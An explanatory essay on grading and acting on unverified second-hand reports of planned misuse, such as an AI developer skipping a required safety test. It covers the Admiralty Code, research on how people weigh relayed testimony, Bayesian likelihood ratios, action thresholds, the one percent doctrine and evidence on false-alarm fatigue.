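# Acting on Unverified Second-Hand Reports of Planned Misuse of Powerful Systems

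## What a second-hand report is and how officials grade it

A second-hand report is information that reaches a person in authority through at least one other person who did not see the evidence for it. Police officers, ministers, regulators, legislators and company directors all receive such reports. A few concern the planned misuse of something powerful, such as an army or an advanced AI system. These are hard to handle because the person who brings them usually cannot judge them, and the person in authority often has no quick way to reach someone who can. A false alarm is action on a report that turns out to be untrue, and a missed warning is a true report on which nobody takes adequate action. Armed forces have had a written system for grading reports since the Second World War, and psychologists have tested how people use it.

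Suppose an engineer works at a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models. She tells a friend that the company will release a new model on Friday without its required safety test. On Wednesday morning the friend, who has no technical training, calls the regulator and repeats what she told him.

The engineer is the *origin*, the person who saw or heard what is reported. The friend is an *intermediary*, who passes on what the origin said without having seen the evidence. The regulator is the *official*, a term that covers any person or body with authority to act on the report, in government or on a company's board. The friend describes a *safety bypass*, which means releasing or using a system without a required test, approval or safeguard.

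The chain may be longer than it looks. The engineer is the origin if she read the release schedule herself. But if a colleague on the release team told her about it, the colleague is the origin, the engineer is another intermediary, and the regulator is hearing the story third-hand. The friend may not know how she found out, and he is unlikely to mention it unless someone asks.

The friend's report can go wrong in three ways. He may be dishonest, perhaps because he has a grudge against the company or has bet on a fall in its share price. He may be honest but have misunderstood the engineer. Or he may have understood her correctly when she herself was wrong, perhaps because an outside contractor ran the test last week and nobody told her team. Each failure needs its own check. The regulator can test the friend's honesty by asking who he is, what he stands to gain and whether he will take a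 call back. To test his understanding, she needs the engineer's words and someone who knows the field. Only evidence from inside the laboratory can settle whether the engineer was right. After a long conversation with a sincere and frightened man, an official can easily forget that his sincerity doesn't show whether the test was run.

### What a non-expert can pass on

Lack of expertise damages some parts of a message much more than others. The friend doesn't need to understand anything about AI to repeat "Friday", the name of the model, the name of the manager who approved the release or the place where the conversation happened. He can also repeat exact words, especially if he wrote them down the same evening, and the words he does not understand are sometimes the most useful. If he recalls an odd technical name for the test that he could hardly have invented, the regulator can look for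 a test of that name.

Technical remarks often lose their exact meaning when people repeat them. The friend's phrase "without its safety test" could summarize several different remarks by the engineer. She may have said that the laboratory had dropped the test, that it had run the test on an earlier version of the model, that the test was complete but nobody had signed the result, or that the test would take place after a limited release to a few customers. Some of these are safety bypasses and some may be permissible. The word "required" is equally ambiguous, since the requirement could come from a statute, company policy or the engineer's view of good practice.

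Retelling distorts severity more than any other detail. A listener who cannot judge the danger relies mostly on the speaker's tone, so a tired engineer's complaint about her employer can become a warning of catastrophe by the time it reaches the regulator. A calm engineer's account of a grave danger can likewise come to sound minor. The interviewer therefore does best to ask what the engineer said before asking what the friend concluded from it. If the friend says that the release is "really dangerous", it is useful to ask what the engineer said that made him think so.

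### Four responses open to the official

The regulator does not have to choose between believing the friend and dismissing him. She has four responses, in rising order of cost.

She can *file the report*, with the date, the caller's details and the engineer's words as the caller remembers them. A filed report is useful if it helps explain a later one. Here it is of little use, because filing a report on Wednesday without acting on it does little to prevent Friday's release.

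She can *check it quietly*. She might ask the laboratory for the date and result of the test, search the documents it has submitted, or ask the friend whether the engineer would speak to her directly. This takes hours and harms nobody if the report is false, but it puts the engineer at risk. If only five people knew of the plan and she asks about that one test, the company will know that one of them has talked. She would reveal less by asking for all the test records, or by sending the same request to several laboratories.

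She can *take a reversible precaution*, such as asking the company to hold the release for two days while she reads the test record, or telling it to preserve its documents. Some precautions are more reversible than others. After the hold, the company can still release the model on Sunday, but if a competitor launches on Saturday, the company will not get back the customers it loses.

Or she can *intervene openly* by forbidding the release, announcing an investigation or sending inspectors. If the report was false, she can withdraw the order, but she can't undo the news coverage.

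Officials who hear of a planned coup have the same four responses available. They can note the rumour, find out discreetly whether the named units have exercises scheduled, change the guard at the broadcasting station for a week, or arrest the officers. In both cases the choice depends on how likely the report is to be true and how much harm each mistake would do. A response's *action threshold* is the probability above which it is worth taking. Before officials can compare a report with a threshold, they need a systematic way to grade the report.

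### The Admiralty Code

The best-known way to grade such reports is the Admiralty Code, also called the NATO system. *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the Naval Intelligence Division of the British Admiralty during the Second World War. Its users give every report a letter for *source reliability*, how far one can trust the source, and a digit for *information credibility*, how likely that particular report is to be true. The definitions below follow NATO's standard of January 2003, STANAG 2511, which Valentina Dragos copied out for a university forum.

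| Letter | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | A tried and trusted source on which the user can depend |
| B | Usually reliable | A source with past successes, but some doubt remains in the particular case |
| C | Fairly reliable | A source of occasional past use that deserves some confidence |
| D | Not usually reliable | A source of past use that has been unreliable more often than not |
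| E | Unreliable | A source of past use that has proved to deserve no confidence |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | A source with no past use |

| Digit | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | The information certainly comes from a different source than the existing information on the subject |
| 2 | Probably true | Independence is uncertain, but the number and quality of earlier reports make the information likely |
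| 3 | Possibly true | Confirmation is lacking, but the information fits the known behaviour of the person or body concerned |
| 4 | Doubtful | The information tends to conflict with known behaviour |
| 5 | Improbable | The information contradicts earlier reports, or conflicts sharply with known behaviour |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | There is no known behaviour with which to compare the information |

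The standard requires users to judge the letter and the digit separately. A probably true report from a usually reliable source gets B2, and a report from the same source whose truth nobody can assess gets B6.

The engineer's friend gets an F because he has never given the regulator anything before, and the letters A to E all require a record. F means only that the official does not know whether the source is reliable. The US Army's field manual FM 2-22.3, in the table reproduced in the encyclopedia article *Intelligence source and information reliability*, describes a source marked F as one that "may or may not be reliable". The worst mark is E, which a source gets by being wrong repeatedly. People easily mistake F for the worst mark because it comes last and is the failing grade in many schools.

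Nearly everyone who calls with news of this kind will be graded F because they have no record of past reports to judge them by. An intelligence service may run an informant for years and see whether his reports prove true, but hardly anyone hears of more than one planned safety bypass or coup. An office that set aside all F reports would lose almost everything that members of the public could tell it about rare events.

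The letter also works poorly for a chain of people. It grades one source, but this report has two, the friend and the engineer. Both are new to the regulator, so both are graded F, but the engineer works where the evidence is and can understand it, and the friend has neither advantage. A fuller judgement of a source's reliability would cover access and competence as well as record, but the letters in the NATO text depend only on past use. A regulator who writes down a single F leaves out the most promising fact about the report, that it began with somebody in a position to know.

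The digit depends on what the regulator already knows about the laboratory. If she doesn't know how it has handled earlier releases, the digit is 6 and the report is F6. If the laboratory has cut corners before, the story fits its record and the digit is 3. If it has always run its tests on time, the story conflicts with its record and the digit is 4, or 5 if a certificate for this test is already on file.

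The digits 3, 4 and 5 measure how well a report fits with past conduct, a rough stand-in for the *base rate*, or how often events of the reported kind happen. Past conduct is often a good guide, but a true report of a first offence will always look doubtful on this scale, as will a true report of a coup in a country whose army has always stayed out of politics. A digit of 4 or 5 is a reason to look for other evidence, but it should not be taken as a sign that somebody has checked the report and found problems with it.

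To grade a report with a digit of 1, the official needs *corroboration*, which is support from evidence that does not depend on the same origin. Suppose that on Wednesday afternoon a journalist rings the regulator with the same story. If the journalist has seen the release schedule, the report now has real support. If the journalist was at dinner with the friend, or with another of the engineer's friends, the regulator still has only the engineer's word. An official in a hurry can easily mistake the two calls for two sources. *Circular reporting* is the error of counting one origin's claim as several confirmations because it arrives by several routes. The NATO definition guards against it by requiring certainty that the sources differ.

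### How people use the grades

The instruction to judge letter and digit separately has not worked well. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, a study for the US Army Research Institute, describes an army field exercise in which Baker, McKendry and Mace examined the ratings on incoming reports. Fewer than half of the reports had a rating. Of those that did, 87 per cent had a matching letter and digit (A1, B2, C3 and so on), and 74 per cent were rated B2, so the ratings did little to distinguish one report from another. In a follow-up, Baker and Mace compared the ratings of officers on an intelligence course with the school's own answers. The officers differed from the school on the letter about 15 per cent of the time and on the digit about 49 per cent. A flow diagram of simple questions, meant to lead them to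 the right grade, did not improve their ratings.

Samet himself looked at the other end of the process, the person who receives a graded report and has to make something of it. His subjects were 37 army captains near the end of their intelligence training, who did the same written tasks twice, two weeks apart. One task was to state the probability that a reported attack would happen, given only the grade. These are the average answers, as chances in a hundred:

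| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 92 | 87 | 81 | 75 |
| 2 | 86 | 81 | 74 | 64 | 56 |
| 3 | 74 | 67 | 60 | 48 | 40 |
| 4 | 55 | 48 | 42 | 32 | 24 |
| 5 | 38 | 31 | 25 | 19 | 14 |

The digit had much more influence than the letter. A confirmed report from an unreliable source (E1) came out at 75, and an improbable report from a completely reliable one (A5) at 38. A fall of two letters had about the same effect as a fall of one digit. When the captains had to choose between two conflicting reports, one with the better letter and the other with the better digit, they chose the one with the better digit 72 per cent of the time in the first session and 78 per cent in the second.

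The captains' individual estimates varied a good deal around these averages. Some took "fairly reliable" to mean a 40% chance and others as much as 80%, and the range for "possibly true" was the same. One officer could therefore write C3 to mean "somewhat less likely than not" and another could read it as "80% likely". The captains agreed much more about the order of the grades, with an average rank correlation of 0.89 between pairs. The code is therefore tolerable for ranking reports but poor for stating how probable they are. Samet excluded 12 of the 49 officers who attended both sessions because their answers were incoherent, so the real spread of estimates may well be wider. Kelly and colleagues also note that in a third of cases in Samet's study, a captain's choice between two reports did not clearly match the probabilities he had given for them.

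Samet's explanation for the link between the scales is sensible. An official who knows only who sent a report has no better estimate of its truth than the sender's reliability. Only 10 of the 37 captains treated the letter and digit as independent, as the army's manual told them to. The other 27 expected a good letter to come with a good digit, and 24 of the 37 said afterwards that they could not really judge the two separately.

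Kelly, Budescu, Dhami and Mandel studied these questions again with larger groups, first 74 working intelligence analysts (52 from Canada and 22 from the United Kingdom) and then 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States. Each participant saw six grades, without any report attached, and used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with each grade would be, and how likely they would be to use it. The researchers asked most of the questions twice to see whether people gave the same answers.

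A better letter and a better digit each raised the ratings, but the strong preference for the digit that Samet found had mostly disappeared. Analysts rated E1 as only slightly more accurate than A5, and their accuracy ratings did not differ in the less extreme comparisons (A3 against C1, C5 against E3). When rating trustworthiness, analysts gave the higher mark to the information with the better letter in all three comparisons, although the question was about the information and not its source. The public did the same in two of the three. Samet's captains had imagined an attack on a camp, while Kelly's participants had only bare codes, which may explain part of the difference between the studies. The finding on trust is the useful one for an official. If she asks her staff whether they *trust* the report about Friday's release, they are likely to tell her about the friend, whereas asking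 whether it is *accurate* is more likely to make them think about the laboratory.

Earlier work by some of the same researchers had suggested that people answer repeated questions most consistently when letter and digit agree, as in A1 or E5, and least consistently when they clash, as in A5 or E1. In the new study, analysts were most consistent on grades in between, such as A3 and C5, and least consistent when letter and digit agreed completely. The pattern depends partly on the scoring method, because grades like A1 attract extreme answers, which the older method favoured and the new one mildly penalises. Kelly and colleagues call the evidence on agreement between letter and digit inconclusive. The finding that analysts and the public read the grades in much the same way looks firmer, although 62 per cent of the analysts knew the scales, compared with 13 per cent of the public.

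Kelly's experiments used no grades containing an F or a 6, and Samet left both out of his probability questions on the ground that nobody could put a number on them. The research is therefore thinnest on the grade that the engineer's friend would get. In another task, Samet told the captains the letter on a report and asked which digit probably went with it. For a report marked F, the 27 captains who linked the scales put 27 per cent on 6, the logical partner, 40 per cent on "doubtful" or "improbable", and only 20 per cent on "confirmed" or "probably true". If F simply meant "unknown" to them, they had no reason to favour the low ratings. The group was small and the question indirect, but the result suggests that trained officers lean towards reading "we do not know this source" as "this source is probably wrong".

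When people know a source is weak, they can err in the other direction. Johnson (1974), in *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference*, another study for the US Army Research Institute, gave 22 enlisted men a puzzle with two urns, one holding mostly red balls and the other mostly blue. In the puzzle, the experimenter drew balls from one urn and handed them to an agent, who reported their colours without knowing which urn they had come from. The men knew how often each agent told the truth, which was 60, 70, 80, 90 or 100 per cent of the time. They had to name the likelier urn and give odds. They almost always picked the right urn, and their odds were usually too cautious. But the odds did not fall far enough as the agents became less truthful, and for the 60 per cent agent they were generally too high.

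The men's own accounts show why. Of the 21 whose answers Johnson analysed, 20 said that they worked out the odds as if the report were true and then multiplied them by the agent's reliability. If the red urn holds 90 red balls and 10 blue, and the blue urn holds the reverse, a truthful report of one red ball makes the red urn nine times as likely as the blue. If the agent is right only 60 per cent of the time, the multiplying rule gives odds of 5.4 to 1, but the correct odds are about 1.4 to 1. A report from an agent who is right half the time carries no information and should leave the odds even, but the rule gives 4.5 to 1. An official who hears an alarming story from an unreliable intermediary and discounts it a little is making this mistake.

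### What the critics would put in its place

Samet wanted to replace the double grade with one number, the analyst's estimate of the probability that the report is true after weighing the source's record, other reports and the circumstances. The office would still record each source's successes and failures, perhaps with separate scores for separate subjects. He admitted that it would be very hard to get people to produce well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 70 per cent of the reports marked 70 per cent prove true. He thought feedback would help. That is realistic for a headquarters that handles hundreds of reports a week, but a regulator who hears about one alleged safety bypass a year would need many years to get enough feedback.

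Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, argue that grading schemes of this kind mask the analyst's subjective judgement when they should guide it, because each letter looks like a measurement but records one person's impression. They would replace rigid, all-purpose scales with flexible guidelines suited to the context, including a list of questions for analysts to ask themselves about each piece of information. Kelly and colleagues also mention a scheme by Icard with nine described categories, in which the source is honest, imprecise or dishonest and the content is true, indeterminate or false. This scheme is attractive for second-hand reports because it separates an intermediary who lies from one who garbles, which the Admiralty letters do not. Kelly and colleagues propose comparing the Admiralty code with alternatives like this one, so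 for now the case for replacing it rests more on its known faults than on proof that anything else works better.

Following guidelines in the spirit of Irwin and Mandel would take the regulator little effort. Beside F6, she could add a few plain lines saying that the caller is new to the office, gave his name and number, and has no technical training. She could note that he repeats the words "going out Friday" and the name of the test, and that he says the engineer works on the release but has not said how the engineer knows. She could also record that there is no second source. A colleague who picks up the file on Thursday morning could then see that the next step is to ring the friend and ask how the engineer found out.

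## How much a relayed report is worth and when it is enough to act on

The friend's call gets an F6 on the Admiralty Code, but that grade does not tell the regulator how likely the story is to be true. To choose between filing the call, investigating it for an afternoon and stopping Friday's release, she needs a rough probability and a threshold to compare it with. She can estimate the probability with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief given new evidence.

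### What happens to the engineer's evidence on the way

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 1 in 1,000 is the same as odds of 1 to 999. The rule is:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The odds before the report come from the base rate. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. If people would make the report equally often either way, the ratio is 1 and the report doesn't change the odds.

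Nobody has measured these quantities for AI releases, so every number in this example is invented. Suppose developers skip a required test in 1 out of 1,000 releases. If the laboratory is skipping the test, the engineer reports it with probability 0.5, since she may not notice or may keep quiet. If the laboratory is not skipping the test, she mistakenly reports that it is with probability 0.005, perhaps because she never heard about the outside contractor. The likelihood ratio of her report is 0.5 divided by 0.005, which is 100. If she had called the regulator herself, the odds that the laboratory was skipping the test would have risen to 100 to 999, a probability of 9.1%.

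The probability is low, even with such a good witness, because skipped tests are rare. In 100,000 releases, there would be 100 skipped tests, and engineers like her would report 50 of them. They would also raise mistaken warnings about roughly 500 of the other 99,900 releases, so only 50 of about 550 warnings would be true.

Now add the friend. When the engineer makes such a statement, he passes it on with probability 0.8. When she has said nothing of the kind, he produces the same report with probability 0.02, by misunderstanding some other remark. His call can therefore come about in two ways, and the regulator has to count both:

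Probability of the call if the claim is true: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.41

Probability of the call if the claim is false: 0.005 × 0.8 + 0.995 × 0.02 = 0.0239

The ratio falls from 100 to about 17, and the probability that the laboratory is skipping its test is about 1.7%.

The soldiers in Johnson's urn experiment would have got this badly wrong. If they had treated the friend as 80% reliable, their multiplying rule would have given a ratio of 80 and a probability of 7.4%, because it leaves out the possibility that the engineer never said it. Johnson suggested, among other remedies, making people list the other events that could have led to an unreliable report. The regulator could do this in a minute by writing down what else the engineer might have said to her friend.

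In this example, most false calls would come from the friend's own misunderstandings. Of about 2,390 false calls in 100,000 releases, only 400 would start with a mistaken engineer. If the friend never forgot or withheld a warning, the ratio would rise only from 17 to about 20. If he misunderstood a tenth as often, it would rise to about 67, and the probability to 6.3%. So the regulator should use the call to find out whether he could have misheard. His notes from the same evening, or a technical name he could not have made up, would help her far more than his assurance that he always passes things on.

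The friend's reliability also limits how much the engineer's evidence can be worth. Even if she always spoke up when the laboratory skipped a test and never otherwise, the ratio for the friend's call would reach a maximum of 0.8 divided by 0.02, or 40, and the probability would still be only 3.8%. Weak evidence loses much less when he relays it. If the engineer's report had a ratio of 2, it would still have a ratio of about 1.9 after he repeated it. Johnson remarks that people do not seem to see this, and that they fail to discount strong evidence more heavily than weak evidence when both come from the same doubtful source.

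Each further retelling weakens the report. If the friend told his sister, who hears and repeats things as reliably as he does, and she called the regulator, the ratio would fall to about 9 and the probability to about 0.9%.

### Schum's work on chains of evidence

David Schum of Rice University did much of the early work on calculations like these, which he studied as *cascaded inference*, or reasoning in which one uncertain conclusion rests on another. Schum and Martin (1982), in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, applied it to testimony in criminal trials. For hearsay, they ask separately whether the absent person observed the event and whether she told the witness anything about it. Listeners easily confuse these questions, but the witness may be attributing to her something she never said.

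A chain of testimony is never stronger than its weakest link, and it can be weaker than every link in it. Here, the engineer's ratio of 100 and the friend's ratio of 40 combine to give 17. The more unusual the reported event, the more credible its source may have to be.

Schum and Martin distinguish bias, a preference for or against giving certain testimony, from untruthfulness. They find that testimony gains weight when the witness would have preferred not to give it. Suppose the friend owns shares in the laboratory and would lose money if the regulator stopped the release. He might pass on a real warning only 60 per cent of the time, but he would also be less likely to see a scandal in an innocent remark, say with probability 0.005 instead of 0.02. The ratio for his call would then be about 38, more than double the original. A friend who had bet against the shares might be sincere, but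 his report would still deserve less weight because he would be more likely to hear what he hoped to hear.

Schum and Martin argue that a party's failure to produce evidence is sometimes as informative as testimony. If the regulator asks for a record that every laboratory keeps, and this one cannot find it by Thursday, she has learned something, but how much depends on how often laboratories with nothing to hide also lose their records.

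### A second friend calls

If another person with no technical training calls the regulator an hour later and tells the same story, the value of the second call depends on where that caller got the story. Schum and Kelly (1973), in *A Problem in Cascaded Inference*, worked out likelihood ratios for several unreliable sources who report on the same event.

If he heard it from a different engineer, who found out for herself, the two ratios of 17 multiply to about 294, and the probability rises to about 23%. If both friends heard it from the same engineer, the regulator can't multiply. She has to go back to the two possibilities, that the engineer made the statement and that she did not:

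Both calls if the claim is true: 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.02² = 0.3202

Both calls if the claim is false: 0.005 × 0.8² + 0.995 × 0.02² = 0.0036

The ratio is about 89 and the probability about 8%.

| What the regulator has | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 1 | 0.1% |
| One friend | 17 | 1.7% |
| One friend, with an infallible engineer | 40 | 3.8% |
| Two friends of the same engineer | 89 | 8% |
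| The engineer herself | 100 | 9.1% |
| Two friends of two independent engineers | 294 | 23% |

The second friend of the same engineer is still valuable because two people are unlikely to misunderstand her in the same way, so his report makes the regulator nearly sure that she said it. But it doesn't reduce the chance that she was wrong, so a third friend adds little, and no number of such friends can raise the ratio above the engineer's own 100. This limit is why circular reporting does harm, as it did with the Iraqi informant known as Curveball.

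Even the figure of 8% holds only if the friends misunderstand independently. If they heard the same ambiguous remark, they could easily make the same mistake. If one told the other what to think of it, the second call may add nothing, leaving the ratio near 17. The regulator should therefore ask each caller whom he has talked to about it. Schum and Martin's formula for two witnesses allows for one having influenced the other.

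The researchers also tested whether people make these allowances unaided. Twenty Rice students who had never taken a college course in probability read testimony in 12 invented criminal cases. In one part of the study, the students judged how strongly each piece of testimony pointed to guilt or innocence. In another, they estimated the separate probabilities behind it, such as how likely the witness was to give this testimony if the event had not happened, and the researchers combined these estimates.

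In four places, two witnesses of about equal credibility testified to the same thing. When the students judged each witness as a whole, they gave the second about as much weight as the first, although he was largely repeating what they had already heard. The fitted slope between the two weights, where 1 means equal weight, ranged from 0.84 to 1.16 across the four cases. When the researchers computed the weights from the detailed estimates, the slope fell to between 0.17 and 0.66, because the same students had allowed for the repetition when answering questions that drew their attention to it.

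The students had more trouble with contradictory testimony. In 57 of 120 judgements, they either ignored a witness who contradicted the previous one or counted him in favour of the same conclusion, even though their own detailed answers pointed the other way. An official who has heard an alarming story might well treat the laboratory's later denial the same way. The students were few, and Schum and Martin warn that no correct weight exists for testimony of this kind, so they could test only whether each person's judgements were consistent. The results are still reason enough for the regulator to estimate the parts separately before she forms a view of the whole.

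Her estimates will be rough, and the base rate is the least certain of them. After the friend's call, the story is 15% likely to be true if laboratories skip required tests in 1 release out of 100, but only 0.17% likely if they skip them in 1 out of 10,000. Questioning the friend more closely won't tell her which rate is right, but she may not need to know, because some responses make sense across most of that range.

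### The action threshold

Let B be the loss that a response prevents if the report is true, and C the cost of the response if the report is false. If the probability that the report is true is p, responding brings an expected gain of p × B and an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. The gain is larger when

p > C / (C + B)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. An equivalent, simpler rule is to respond when the odds that the report is true exceed C divided by B. The regulator then only has to judge how many times worse a catastrophe would be than a needless response, without assigning the catastrophe a monetary value.

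Let B be 1,000, in any unit. If asking for the test record costs 1, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. If forbidding the release costs 50, the threshold is 50/1,050, or about 4.8%. With the friend's report, the probability is 1.7%, which is high enough to justify asking for the record but well short of justifying a ban. The threshold for asking is almost the same as the base rate, so on these figures she would have some reason to check the test record for every release without waiting for a report.

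The reversible two-day hold from the first day of the story falls somewhere in between. At a probability of 1.7%, the regulator can justify any response that costs less than about 17 if the report is false. Whether the hold qualifies depends mostly on how much business the company would lose by Sunday.

This treats each response separately, but a check is useful mainly because it can change what the official does next. Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to do nothing, order a test or start treatment at once. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has the disease. Below the lower one the doctor should neither test nor treat, above the upper one she should treat without testing, and in between she should test and base treatment on the result. Both thresholds depend on the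 test's reliability and risk.

Suppose the regulator's check would expose 90% of real bypasses and wrongly suggest a bypass in 5% of proper releases. If the check itself counts as a loss of 1, and she forbids the release only when it turns up a problem, checking is the best choice when the probability of a bypass is between about 0.4% and 32%. At 1.7%, checking has an expected net value of about 12, while an immediate ban has an expected loss of about 32. Even at 9.1%, the figure for a call from the engineer herself, checking has an expected net value of about 79, compared with about 46 for an immediate ban. The 4.8% threshold applies when the regulator has no time to check, for example if the friend calls on Friday morning, an hour before the release.

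The two-threshold model may still understate how useful checking is. Mungan points out in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that the model assumes every test result is positive or negative, whereas many are graded. A doctor can set the cut-off according to how strongly she already suspects the disease, and ignoring this leads to too little testing. A test record is also a graded result. With one weak report, the regulator might intervene only if the record is missing altogether, but an unsigned page might be enough if there are two independent reports.

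Mistakes about corroboration can also push a regulator over a threshold. Suppose the harm from a ban would be 150 because hospitals already use the model, which puts the threshold at 13%. If the regulator has no time to check and counts two friends of one engineer as independent sources, she will put the probability at 23% instead of the correct 8%, and forbid a release she would otherwise have allowed.

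### The one percent doctrine

Because B is in the denominator, a large enough danger can lower the threshold to almost zero. Some people conclude that officials should act on any report when the stakes are high enough. The best-known version of this view is the *one percent doctrine*, which the journalist Ron Suskind attributed to the American vice president Dick Cheney in a 2006 book of that name.

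In the PBS NewsHour interview *The One Percent Doctrine*, Suskind described the CIA briefing that gave rise to the doctrine. In November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks, the agency told Cheney that Osama bin Laden had met Pakistani nuclear scientists in Kandahar. Cheney replied that if there was even a one per cent chance that such scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a bomb, the government had to respond as though it were "a certainty". He added that this was not a matter of analysis or of finding a preponderance of evidence.

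This is partly right, because a 1% threshold is correct whenever B is at least 99 times C. A nuclear explosion in a city is more than 99 times as bad as most of the things a government might do to prevent one. An official who refused to look into such a report until it was probably true would make a terrible mistake.

An official who treats a 1% chance as a certainty ignores the harm of acting on a false report, although she will be wrong 99 times in 100. Suppose a response causes a loss of 900 if the report is false and prevents a loss of 1,000 if it is true. It is worth taking only if the report has more than about a 47% chance of being true. At 1%, the response has an expected net loss of 881, yet an official who was certain of the report would approve it. The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors* describes the effect as separating analysis from action and making mere suspicion the standard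 for acting.

No government could apply the doctrine consistently either. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), a review of Suskind's book, notes that the Bush administration had obviously not reacted to every one-per-cent threat as though it were certain. Among a hundred unrelated threats of that kind, one on average would be real, but the government would have to respond fully to all of them. In practice officials would have to choose among them, and choosing would require the analysis they are supposed to set aside under the doctrine.

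Hoaxers could exploit such a rule. A caller who wants to stop a rival's release can invent both a danger and its size, and if officials respond to claimed stakes alone, the most exaggerated claim will get the strongest response. Philosophers call an extreme form of this problem "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger extracts money by threatening a harm so vast that even a minute chance of it seems to outweigh the payment. The regulator can partly protect herself by remembering that such a rule attracts false reports, which lowers the likelihood ratio. If the prospect of stopping a release raised the friend's chance of a false call from 0.02 to 0.1, the ratio would drop from 17 to about 4 and the probability to about 0.4%, which is barely enough to justify a check and far too low to justify a ban.

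Drastic action can also cause a catastrophe. A president who arrests a dozen officers on a rumour may provoke the coup he feared, and a preventive attack on another country may start a larger war. If officials must treat a 1% chance of disaster as a certainty, the doctrine requires them both to act and to hold back when the response itself has a 1% chance of ending in disaster. The threshold accounts for this risk by including it in C. Suppose that a ban costing 50 also carries a 1% chance of a disaster costing 10,000, because the model controls a power grid. The expected cost of a needless ban is then 150, and the threshold rises from 4.8% to 13%.

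The best defense of taking small probabilities seriously is that doing so rarely forces a choice between a full response and none. Finding the scientists, questioning them and watching their bank accounts would have taken little effort, and each step could have greatly raised or lowered the probability. Hoaxers also have less reason to provoke easy, reversible steps, since they gain little from making a regulator read a test record.

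This reply is persuasive as long as a modest step is available and there is time to take it. When the only effective response is drastic and the deadline is an hour away, the official has to compare whatever probability she has against the full threshold. If all she has is a single report from an untrained intermediary, she will usually have to let the event go ahead, and occasionally a disaster she was warned about will follow.

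### Whether false alarms dull later responses

Each response to a false report may make people take the next warning less seriously. If it does, that harm belongs in C. Researchers have studied this question with automated alarms in hospitals and cockpits and with public warnings. Much of the work on public warnings concerns tornadoes in the United States, where forecasters keep count of their mistakes. The National Weather Service counts a warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports that 74 per cent of the Service's tornado warnings over a recent five-year period were false by that measure.

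The strongest evidence that false alarms do harm comes from Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). They compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more expected deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries. They also concluded that the Weather Service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to reduce false alarms, because the effects roughly cancelled out.

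Simmons and Sutter inferred people's behaviour from casualties, whereas Trainor and colleagues asked households, within a month of a warning, what they had done. People in counties with a higher share of false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter or any other precaution, but they did not seem to know that false alarms were more common there. About 65 per cent of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false. These impressions were unrelated to the actual share of false alarms once the researchers allowed for other factors, and they did not predict whether people took precautions.

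This makes the result hard to interpret. If people stop responding because they have noticed too many false alarms, their impressions of how often alarms are false ought to affect whether they respond. Some other difference between the counties may explain part of the effect, and Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution".

Other researchers have found no such effect. Trainor and colleagues cite earlier studies of hurricanes, floods and tornadoes in which false alarms did not make people less willing to respond. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that in the southeastern United States, neither a county's actual share of false alarms nor its number of warnings predicted whether people protected themselves. People who believed that false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. The paper concluded that worries about a complacent public "may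 be overblown".

An experiment can avoid the differences between counties because the researchers control how many false alarms each person receives. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn of the University of Washington ran one on weather warnings, and PreventionWeb reports that false alarms contributed to people ignoring advice. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that people trusted the warnings more, and complied more, when the warnings gave a probability. Together, these studies suggest that false alarms can somewhat weaken responses to weather warnings, but the size of the effect, and even its existence outside the laboratory, remain in dispute.

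Repeated false alarms could affect a regulator more than these householders, because she usually learns how each report turned out and may have had to defend a mistake in public. A family that shelters from a tornado loses half an hour and may never hear whether the warning was officially false. But the regulator also has a legal duty to read her mail, colleagues who will notice if she stops, and written records, all of which could reduce the effect. There is little direct evidence on officials. Environmental Health News' *Early flood and fire warnings often go unheeded* (2025), on disasters in Texas and California, lists inconsistent responses by emergency officials and "warning fatigue" among the reasons that warnings fail, but it reports experts' explanations and doesn't measure either factor.

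The regulator also has good reason to revise her estimates after some false alarms. If the same caller has been wrong three times, his likelihood ratio was lower than she thought and she should reduce it. If many callers turn out to have misheard engineers, the 0.02 was too optimistic for all of them. But she should not revise further than the record warrants, and a short record warrants very little change. At a probability of 1.7%, about 58 out of every 59 such reports are false even when her estimates are perfect. After 40 of them, she has an even chance of never having seen a true one, and her staff may reasonably feel that they are wasting their time.

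The checks would still have been worth making, since on the simple figures 40 of them would cost about 40 and prevent an expected loss of about 675. It may help if she tells her staff at the outset how many checks to expect to find nothing. Similarly, people in LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment coped better with warnings that came with a probability. Checking quietly also avoids tiring the public with false alarms. If she does act in public and turns out to be wrong, UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) recommends being open about it, since transparency can limit scepticism about both the message and the body that issued it. A regulator could publish what she knew on Wednesday, how likely she thought the misuse was, and what she found when she looked.

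## The rumour of an attack on Pearl Harbor, January 1941

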